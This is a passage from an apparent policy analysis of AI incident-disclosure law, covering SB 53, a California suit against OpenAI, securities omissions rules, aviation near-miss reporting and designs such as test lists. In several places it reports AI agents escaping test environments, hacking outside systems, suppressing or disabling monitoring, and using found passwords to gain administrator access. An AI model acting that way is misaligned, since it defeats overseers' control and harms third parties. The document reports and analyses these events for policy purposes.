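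California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. He seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could find many more violations if it counted each misleading statement separately, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the penalties.

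OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major developer had found. He pointed to OpenAI's "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

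A company watching all this might decide to keep its next incident to itself. Let L be what it loses if an incident becomes known, S the additional loss if people learn that it hid the incident, and p the chance that the incident comes out anyway. Disclosure costs L for certain, and silence costs p × (L + S) on average, so the company discloses when

p > L / (L + S)

With L at 30 and S at 10, the company discloses if the chance of exposure is above 75%. If the threat of lawsuits raises L to 60, that threshold rises to 86%. OpenAI's chance of exposure in July was probably higher than either figure, so the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly have changed its decision. For an escape that only the company's own staff know about, the chance of exposure might be 10%. With L at 30, S would have to exceed 270 to make disclosure worthwhile. The threat of lawsuits therefore discourages disclosure most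 when outsiders are least likely to learn of an incident another way.

The usual reply is that liability should attach to the harm, not to the report. On this view, Bonta is suing over unsafe testing and misleading assurances, and could have brought the same case if a journalist had exposed the attack. This is a good answer to the complaint that suing is unfair to a company that confessed, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives, because a report makes a possible lawsuit likely even if the law attaches no penalty to reporting. The company still compares a certain L with a smaller chance of L. Liability for harm avoids discouraging reports only if the harm would have come out anyway, or if hiding it would cost the company enough extra.

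Bonta's case includes both kinds of pressure. He cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, so the company's candour supplied some of his evidence. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If a court penalises that silence as well, S will rise along with L.

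OpenAI made its October disclosure after Bonta had opened his investigation, and the following month it published research on how models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The investigation evidently didn't silence the company. The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, so any effect has yet to appear.

### When not knowing is safer

SB 53's deadline starts at discovery, so a developer that never discovers an incident never has to report it. If the attack on Hugging Face had been reportable and the deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August. If better monitoring had caught the agents on 9 July, it would have been due on 24 July. Weaker monitoring would have given OpenAI 11 more days to report, and if neither company had noticed the attack, the deadline might never have started.

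It's also unclear when a company has "discovered" an incident. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. An engineer may see a strange log entry without knowing that it's evidence of an incident, so whether the company has discovered one may depend on how much further it investigates.

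The harm threshold adds to the problem. Suppose a developer's staff notice that an agent has switched off part of its monitoring. If they stop there, the event probably counts as a malfunction. If they investigate, they may find deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they must report within 15 days. If such a finding has a 10% chance and would cost the company 50 through lawsuits and delays, the investigation has an expected legal cost of 5. A company that expects to gain only 3 from what it learns is better off not investigating, even if the public would gain far more. The same incentive can make a developer skip a dangerous-capability test.

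Developers have several reasons not to avoid looking for incidents. A developer usually wants to know why its agents misbehave, since the next escape might destroy its own data. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and then follow those procedures. Employees can report certain dangers with legal protection. New York's deadline helps a little because the clock starts when a developer has "good reason to believe" an incident occurred, which comes before certainty. The duty to monitor that OpenAI has proposed would help more, since a company could then break the law by failing to look for incidents.

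The threshold also affects what the public learns from the state's annual summary of incidents. One developer has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, yet the first summary could include few or none of these events. A reader who didn't know the definition might conclude that little went wrong in 2026.

### What aviation learned from near misses

American aviation collects reports of near misses, the kind of event that SB 53 leaves out. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots outside the company.

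The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided it was inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years. In the earlier formula, reporting doesn't raise the chance of punishment, and it lowers the penalty.

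The system has received more than two million reports and has used them to issue warnings about confusing procedures and faulty equipment. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, but made the reports confidential and free of punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control service, reported that controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers can't have become that much more careless in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have been the kinds of events they had previously kept quiet about.

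Flying became safer over these decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from near-miss reports. The number of reports also can't show how often a given mistake happens, because American pilots choose whether to report.

California has also taken a small step toward separating incident reporting from enforcement. The July 2025 bill would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, who can sue them. The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. But the office may share them with other state agencies, so a developer's lawyer would have to assume that the Attorney General might read them. The incident provisions also contain no rule against using a report as evidence.

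Copying the aviation system in full would be difficult. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a report of hundreds of agents attacking a well-known platform would reveal who filed it even without a name. NASA's system also protects individuals, while most AI incident reports would come from companies. But an engineer who mistakenly left a monitor off is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a chart, and could benefit from similar protection.

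The attack on Hugging Face would have been a poor candidate for leniency because it had a victim, and leniency in aviation doesn't cover accidents either. The dozens of escapes that OpenAI reportedly kept from the public are better candidates, at least those that harmed nobody outside the company. Other developers could learn from them which kinds of test environment fail, as other airlines' pilots could have learned from United's warning.

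## How securities law treats omissions

Aviation gets honest reports partly by promising leniency, while American securities law relies mainly on the threat of liability. Like SB 53, securities law lists what companies must disclose and forbids them to mislead. Courts have spent decades deciding when a company's silence misleads investors.

### Which facts matter

Companies don't have to tell investors everything they know. Most of their duties concern *material* facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had to tell shareholders before a vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or in other words, that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information shareholders have. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder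 *might* find important, because it feared managers would bury shareholders in trivia.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied this definition to securities fraud and to events that may never happen. Basic had denied merger talks three times while it was holding them. The Court said whether such talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion can matter more than an even chance of losing $10 million, since the expected losses are $100 million and $5 million. The Court added that silence isn't misleading unless a company has a duty to disclose, so Basic could have answered "no comment".

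On this reasoning, an AI developer may have to disclose the risk of a disaster it considers unlikely, but only because of what the disaster would cost its investors. If a model helped criminals do $1 billion of damage to strangers, shareholders would lose only what the developer had to pay and the revenue from customers who left, whereas SB 53 counts the full $1 billion.

A company also can't defend itself by showing that it answered every question on the form accurately. The SEC's Rule 12b-20 requires it to add any material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. Suppose a company correctly names its largest customer, as required, but knows the customer has just cancelled its contract. If the contract is material, the company has to disclose the cancellation too.

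### Half-truths and pure omissions

A *half-truth* is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A *pure omission* is silence on a subject the company hasn't spoken about. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, a unanimous decision of April 2024.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is high in sulfur, and an international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel was about to reduce demand for it. Investors sued, alleging that Macquarie had concealed how much the subsidiary depended on this fuel, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Securities Fraud Statute Does Not Proscribe Pure Omissions*. The SEC's Item 303 requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court held that even if Macquarie broke that rule, investors could not sue over the silence alone under Rule 10b-5(b),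 part of the main anti-fraud rule. They would have to show that the silence made something Macquarie said misleading.

The Court illustrated the distinction with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

Companies still have reasons to disclose what the rules require. The SEC can punish a pure omission of a required item, and Section 11(a) of the Securities Act lets private investors sue over one in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells new shares. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the Court cited Section 11(a) as context for its decision. Because Congress had expressly made companies liable there for leaving out required facts, the Court would not read the same liability into a rule that didn't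 mention it.

### One sentence in a system card

The developer whose model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks might write in its system card, "Before release, an outside firm tested the model's hacking ability and found it below our threshold." If that sentence is literally true and readers would care about each fact in the table, a court using the securities tests would probably treat the omissions as follows.

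| What the developer knows and leaves out | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The score was 40% and the threshold is 50% | Lawful, because readers correctly believe that the model passed |
| The firm tested an early version, and the released one scored 55% in the developer's own test | Half-truth, because readers will assume that the result applies to the released model |
| The firm had two days and warned that a longer test would probably give a higher score | Half-truth, because "found" suggests a firmer conclusion than the firm reached |
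| The model also did badly on a test of help with biological weapons | Pure omission, because the sentence is only about hacking |

Deleting the sentence and writing nothing about hacking would be a pure omission, like Macquarie's alleged silence. Under SB 53, a large developer that did this would probably break its duty to summarise its risk assessments, but it would not have made a misleading statement.

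The half-truth rule therefore stops the developer from implying that the model did better than it did, but it does little to make the developer disclose the exact score. It can even discourage voluntary disclosure, since a developer that says nothing about a test has made no statement that a court could find incomplete.

The Court's definition of a pure omission, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, covers silence only "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence". In the economic theory of unraveling, silence nearly always means something. If a developer gives exact figures for four tests and only a general statement for the fifth, an investor could argue that the contrast implies the fifth result was also comfortable. But a reader could at least as naturally infer that the developer is hiding a bad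 score, and a reader who infers that hasn't been deceived.

### Forecasts and their safe harbor

Companies often say less about the future than about the past, because a forecast that turns out wrong can lead to a lawsuit. Congress tried to change this with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements such as sales forecasts and plans. The safe harbor protects a company from private suits if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the result differ. It also protects the company if investors can't prove the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

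Generic warnings may fail the first test. In 2001, American Express said it expected much lower losses on its high-risk bonds for the rest of the year, but soon took a very large charge on them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the company's warnings had been too vague, partly because the wording stayed the same while the problem grew. American Express still won because the investors had not shown that it knew the forecast was false.

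The evidence on whether the safe harbor produced more forecasts is mixed. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that computer and drug companies issued more forecasts after the Act, with larger increases at firms with a higher risk of being sued. That pattern makes the Act a more likely cause than the technology boom of those years. But SEC staff who reviewed the first year of practice reported that companies seemed reluctant to say much more than before.

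Less legal risk doesn't always lead to more disclosure, because some companies issue forecasts to avoid being sued later for hiding bad news. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, 2019) examined court decisions that made securities suits easier or harder to bring, and found that the number of earnings forecasts companies issued rose and fell with the amount of litigation they expected. The safe harbor may have worked better because it lowered the risk of speaking without lowering the risk of silence. It also produced standard warnings, since companies had to supply them to qualify.

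The safe harbor would cover little of a system card, because it protects forecasts, such as "We expect the next model to stay below this threshold," and not statements of fact, such as "this model scored 40%." It also excludes initial public offerings, when investors know the least about a company.

### Why risk warnings become boilerplate

American companies list the main risks to their business, called *risk factors*, in their annual reports and registration statements. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all of the growth. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific, and the share of boilerplate rose.

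Legal incentives help explain this. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to find fault with risk factors that were longer and used more standard language. Lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend adding generic warnings, even if no investor reads them.

Risk factors do give investors some information, though. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks write more about them. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices respond more strongly when the warnings contain specific names, places and amounts. In 2020, to make the useful parts easier to find, the SEC required a summary of no more than two pages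 when the section runs to more than 15, and told companies to put risks that apply to any business at the end, under a separate heading.

A warning can also be a half-truth if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the risk has come true. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue on this reasoning in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If an AI developer warned that its agents "could" escape a test environment when they had already done so, it would face the same objection.

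### Reports of material cyber incidents

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule closer to SB 53's incident reporting requirement, except that the disclosures are public. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the repair. The Attorney General can allow a delay for national security or public safety.

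The SEC's deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, so a company could gain time by postponing that decision. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. SB 53's deadline starts at discovery, so companies have no separate decision to postpone.

Companies at first used the new item to report more than the SEC intended. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to report that Russian state hackers had read some of its executives' email, while saying that the attack had not materially affected its operations. Other companies reported incidents they considered immaterial or had not finished assessing. The law firm Paul Hastings found that fewer than one in ten of the early disclosures described a material impact. Companies may have wanted to look candid or to avoid being accused of silence later.

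In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division responsible for company filings, asked companies to file voluntary breach reports under Item 8.01 instead of Item 1.05, the heading for required reports. He didn't want to discourage voluntary reports, but he thought investors would either overreact or stop paying attention if every minor breach appeared under Item 1.05. Many companies then did so. The two headings let readers see whether a company believes it had to report a breach. SB 53's transparency reports have no such separation, so a reader of a long system card can't easily tell which parts the law required.

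Specific half-truths about cyberattacks have led to penalties. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC almost $7 million in total over how they had described attacks linked to the hacking of SolarWinds, a software supplier. Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described such attacks as hypothetical although it knew of two. Avaya had said that the hackers read a "limited number" of emails, but not that they had also accessed at least 145 files.

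Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, arguing that early publicity helps attackers and interferes with investigations. The rule was still in force at the end of that year. It protects investors in the company whose own systems or data are at risk, so it would not fit well when a developer's agents broke into someone else's systems.

### SB 53's ban on false statements

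SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make statements that are "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The word "misleading" presumably covers half-truths, so on these subjects the ban has much of the effect of Rule 12b-20. For example, a developer can't publish a summary of a risk assessment that reverses the meaning of the full version.

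The good-faith exception protects a developer only if its statement was also reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. On this point, SB 53 is stricter than Rule 10b-5, under which investors must prove that the company meant to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless. SB 53 is more lenient than Section 11, which makes a company liable for even an innocent material error in its registration statement.

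"Materially" is harder to apply in SB 53 than in securities law because the statute doesn't specify a reader. A model's score on a hacking test could be important to a security researcher, irrelevant to most customers and too technical for the general public. Courts could adapt the "reasonable investor" standard to a reasonable member of the public, but they would then have to decide how much that person knows about AI tests.

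Securities law also has means of enforcement that SB 53 lacks. Investors can sue for their own losses, while only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. SEC staff usually read a registration statement before the shares go on sale and send the company questions about it. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors must sign it, and they can be personally liable, as can the banks that sell the shares. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to sign a transparency report, or any official to read it before the model's release.

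Securities law is also stricter about redaction. When a company files an important contract with the SEC, it can redact confidential terms only if they are not material. Under SB 53, a developer can remove even the most important passage from a document if that is necessary to protect a trade secret or security, as long as it describes what it removed. This difference is easier to justify for security than for trade secrets.

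### What Anthropic told investors

An AI developer that sells shares is subject to both securities law and AI transparency laws. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, the first step towards a stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages were about risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

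Anthropic used the later amendments to disclose something that its system cards had not. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up, which Anthropic meets if it observes or expects AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing:

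- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that it had in fact failed to identify one in time in the past. This version also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

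In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain. Both documents can be accurate, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the card would have missed the conclusion about the company. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. SB 53's transparency report also covers a particular model, so a finding about the whole company has no obvious place in it.

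Securities law probably influenced these changes, although Anthropic may have had other reasons. The 2 November addition avoids the problem in the Alphabet case, since a company that has already missed an acceleration shouldn't describe missing one as only a possibility. Likewise, once Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold, saying that it "may imminently" do so would have been misleading. It also couldn't rely on the safe harbor for forecasts, because this was an initial public offering. However, the Mythos 5.2 card had already said that Anthropic would soon publish more on acceleration, so the filing may only have led it to publish sooner.

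The filing also describes risks to Anthropic's own oversight. Nolan quotes a warning that models increasingly perform the company's research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. It added that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

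Mills also reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic had disclosed escapes of this kind in July, but it's unclear how much of this was new because a count of models can't be compared directly with the three incidents Anthropic had mentioned earlier.

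Much of what Anthropic told investors about AI-led research was already public. The company had voluntarily disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, while warning that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. It had also polled 130 research employees in March, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with working without AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing includes $895.4 billion of computing commitments, a figure with less precedent in the company's safety reports. Investors need that figure to judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but rivals can also see it.

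In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the company plays down the danger despite the filing's many warnings. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly while treating AI that improves itself as the core of its business plan. The filing does acknowledge "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and an investor who knew that might expect more than a brief mention.

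The filing is also a poor substitute for a system card. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it expects to speed up research, by how much or when. Its risk factors contain few test results that an outsider could check. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been subject to the same securities rules for years, but AI models are only part of their business, so a worrying fact about one model is less likely to be material to their investors.

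### The August risk report as a test case

Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard it can be to identify a half-truth. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version.

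The Supreme Court dealt with statements of this kind in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). A company doesn't mislead investors merely because its sincere opinion turns out to be wrong, but it can if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A reader of the public sentence could assume that Anthropic was fairly sure the factor was below two, and would want to know that the company thought a higher figure plausible. The difference could matter because the threshold is a factor of two.

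On the other side, the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models at the time were low, but finds it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean towards thinking it had not been. A court would probably find this a close case.

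METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders can't examine that evidence, but investors who sued could ask a court to order Anthropic to produce it if their case survived long enough.

SB 53's ban would be harder to apply. Faster AI research is not one of the statute's catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General would have to argue that a statement about its pace was also a statement about how Anthropic manages those risks. Anthropic could reply that the sentence was honest and reasonable at the time. The company's position towards investors has changed since August, because its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. People who buy those shares can now try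 to sue over a misleading sentence in a risk report or system card, even if the sentence does not concern catastrophic risk.

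## Rules that make silence visible or candour cheaper

Securities law can punish a company for a misleading sentence about a test, but it rarely requires the company to mention the test. A legislature that wants more than SB 53's summaries can make omissions easy to see, so that readers can hold them against the company, or it can reduce what a company loses by being candid.

### A fixed list of tests

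Under the first design, the state publishes a list of tests, and each developer must mark each one "run", "not run" or "withheld", with a reason for withholding. Readers can then tell whether a developer that publishes no result has one.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 developers had no test result. Readers couldn't tell which ones, so they valued every silent developer at 31. With the list, those 200 write "not run", and readers value them at 50, the best guess for an untested model. Any developer that writes "withheld" admits that it has a result. Readers no longer have an innocent explanation for its silence, so unraveling makes all 800 results public.

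The list helps less if publishing a result lowers the developer's payoff by 20 points. Without the list, readers value silence at about 34, so developers publish only scores above 54. With it, readers value a result marked "withheld" at 20, so developers publish only scores above 40. The list raises the share of results made public from 46% to 60%. The other 40% stay hidden because of the loss from publishing, which the list doesn't change.

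Medicine has the best evidence that a list of tests reveals which results went unreported. American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they plan to use to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

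But a list of required disclosures can still have gaps. Since 2007, federal law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that sponsors had posted results for 41% of 4,209 trials within the one-year deadline, and for 64% when late postings were included. The FDA had not yet fined anyone, but the register let the researchers count the missing results.

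Outsiders already keep partial lists of what AI companies haven't disclosed. In a table on incident reporting, the Future of Life Institute (2025) printed "No information found" next to Google DeepMind's name. The entry shows the gap, but readers can't tell whether the company had no reporting procedure or had one but kept it private. Only a rule requiring the company to say which is true would settle this.

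### Why the list can fail

Allowing a "not run" entry makes skipping a test more attractive. In the earlier example, a developer thinks its score is equally likely to be 10 or 40. Without the list, it tests, because testing in private is worth 35.5 points and not testing is worth 31. With the list and free publication, it must publish whatever it finds, so testing is worth 25 points and "not run" is worth 50. Readers will think less of "not run" once they notice which developers choose it, but only if they believe the developer could have run the test. The list should therefore distinguish the tests every developer must run from those a developer may have good reasons to skip.

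Requiring the tests still isn't enough if developers choose how hard they are. Suppose developers have a fair idea of how safe their models are. A strong hacking test catches every model with a true score below 40, while a weak one, run in an afternoon with the safeguards switched on, catches only those below 10. If the form records only "run, no problem found", no developer gains from using the strong test, because a model above 40 passes either one. Everyone uses the weak test, 90% of models pass, and readers value every passing model at 55, even one that scores 12.

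If developers must also state how they ran the test, those with models above 40 will choose the strong test, and readers will value those models at 70. Only developers with models between 10 and 40 will use the weak test, and readers will value those models at 25. So readers need to know the conditions of a test almost as much as its result. But this disclosure works only if readers can recognize a weak test from its description, and most customers can't. The state could set a minimum standard on their behalf. The California Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers.

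A list entry might read:

> For each listed test, a large frontier developer shall enter "run", "not run" or "withheld". If it enters "run", it shall give the result, the model version, the tester, the hours spent and whether safeguards were active. If it enters "not run", it shall give the reason. If it enters "withheld", it shall choose a reason from the state's list and send the result to the state the same day.

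Developers would probably try to evade the rule by writing "withheld, public safety" in every difficult row. Sending the result to the state at the same time makes this less useful, because an official can see whether the reason fits. A developer could also write "not run" when it had run the test. That would be a false statement rather than lawful silence, so the developer could face a penalty if an employee disclosed it or a log leaked.

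How much detail a law should demand depends on its purpose. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as an answer to an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early risks locking in bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed. On this view, the law should produce evidence for later decisions. If so, a framework should at least name the tests and the scores that trigger each safeguard, because a future legislature can't learn anything from a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

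### When companies decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a disclosure rule can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, for example by outweighing every other criterion. An employer that decides its tool doesn't meet this definition has no duty to say so.

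In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers that posted no audit had broken the law. Such an employer might not use an automated hiring tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law. The wording of the law had created another case of uncertain endowment.

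Enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

SB 53's thresholds are more precise than "substantially assists", and few companies come near them. Even so, a developer can decide that a release isn't a new frontier model and publish nothing, and outsiders can't check the training compute. A short clause would help:

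> A frontier developer that releases a general-purpose model without a transparency report shall publish a statement that no report is due and name the condition the model does not meet.

In New York City, a clause like this would have turned 373 missing audits into 373 claims that somebody could check.

### Comply or explain

*Comply or explain* lets a company depart from a standard if it publicly says so and gives its reasons. It suits subjects where one rule won't fit every company. It also removes some uncertainty, because readers know what the company would normally have done and that it chose otherwise.

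Britain made the approach famous with the Cadbury Code of 1992, on how companies run their boards, and much of Europe copied it. Companies mostly complied with these codes but explained their departures badly. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that companies gave no adequate explanation for more than 60% of their departures from recommendations. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but the companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative reasons.

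Shareholders are supposed to punish bad explanations by voting against directors or selling their shares. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *"Comply or Explain"*, found that investors seemed to tolerate departures by companies whose shares were doing well. A fast-growing AI developer could probably expect the same patience. Users and the wider public, who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model, have no shareholder vote.

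Poor explanations don't make the approach worthless. Arcot and Bruno found in related work that companies departing from the code for good, specific reasons performed especially well, so a strict rule would have forced some well-run companies to change. In 2014, the European Commission recommended that each explanation cover how the company departed, why, how it made the decision, what it did instead, and when it expected to comply if the departure was temporary. A clause for AI could turn that advice into a duty:

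> A large frontier developer shall follow the state's testing standard or list each departure from it. For each departure, the developer shall state what it did instead, why the alternative gives at least equal assurance, which officer approved the departure, and when the developer will comply.

The developer could still answer all four points with empty phrases, such as "our approach reflects the evolving state of the science". A regulator that can reject an explanation and publish the rejection would make this harder. "Comply or explain" also needs a standard to comply with. SB 53 has none, so the rule would have little meaning in California until the state adopts the baseline its governor has proposed.

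### A duty that bad results trigger

A legislature can instead require a detailed report only when a result is bad enough. As the theory of bad-news mandates predicts, this reveals the worst cases with little reporting, though it can lead companies with middling results to disclose less. The main deterrent to disclosure is the legal and commercial loss from publishing bad news, and the rule counters it by removing the choice to stay silent.

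American chemical companies have had a duty like this since 1976. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company first decides whether a risk is substantial, and for years many companies decided in their own favour. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports: $15,000 for a study of effects on people and $6,000 for most others, capped at $1 million per company. About 120 companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports in response.

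Some of those filings were probably defensive, so the number overstates how much the companies had hidden. It still suggests that many companies can fail in their duty to report bad results when they decide which results are bad. In the best-known case, DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million over claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

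An AI developer could avoid the duty by setting its own threshold too high, by choosing a weak test or by not testing. A clause can close at least the last of these routes:

> Within 30 days after a model reaches half the state's threshold on a listed test, the developer shall publish the score, an outline of the method and the safeguards it has added. The state shall treat a model that has not taken the test as having reached that level.

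The second sentence makes the law treat silence as the sceptical reader does in the unraveling argument. It also reverses the incentive not to test, since a developer with a safe model now needs the result to avoid the extra duties. But it also penalises a developer with a good excuse, such as that nobody can yet run the test properly. The state should therefore use this rule only for tests that are established and affordable.

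### Protection for candid reports of failure

Like leniency in aviation, a safe harbor for AI incidents would reduce the legal cost of admitting a failure.

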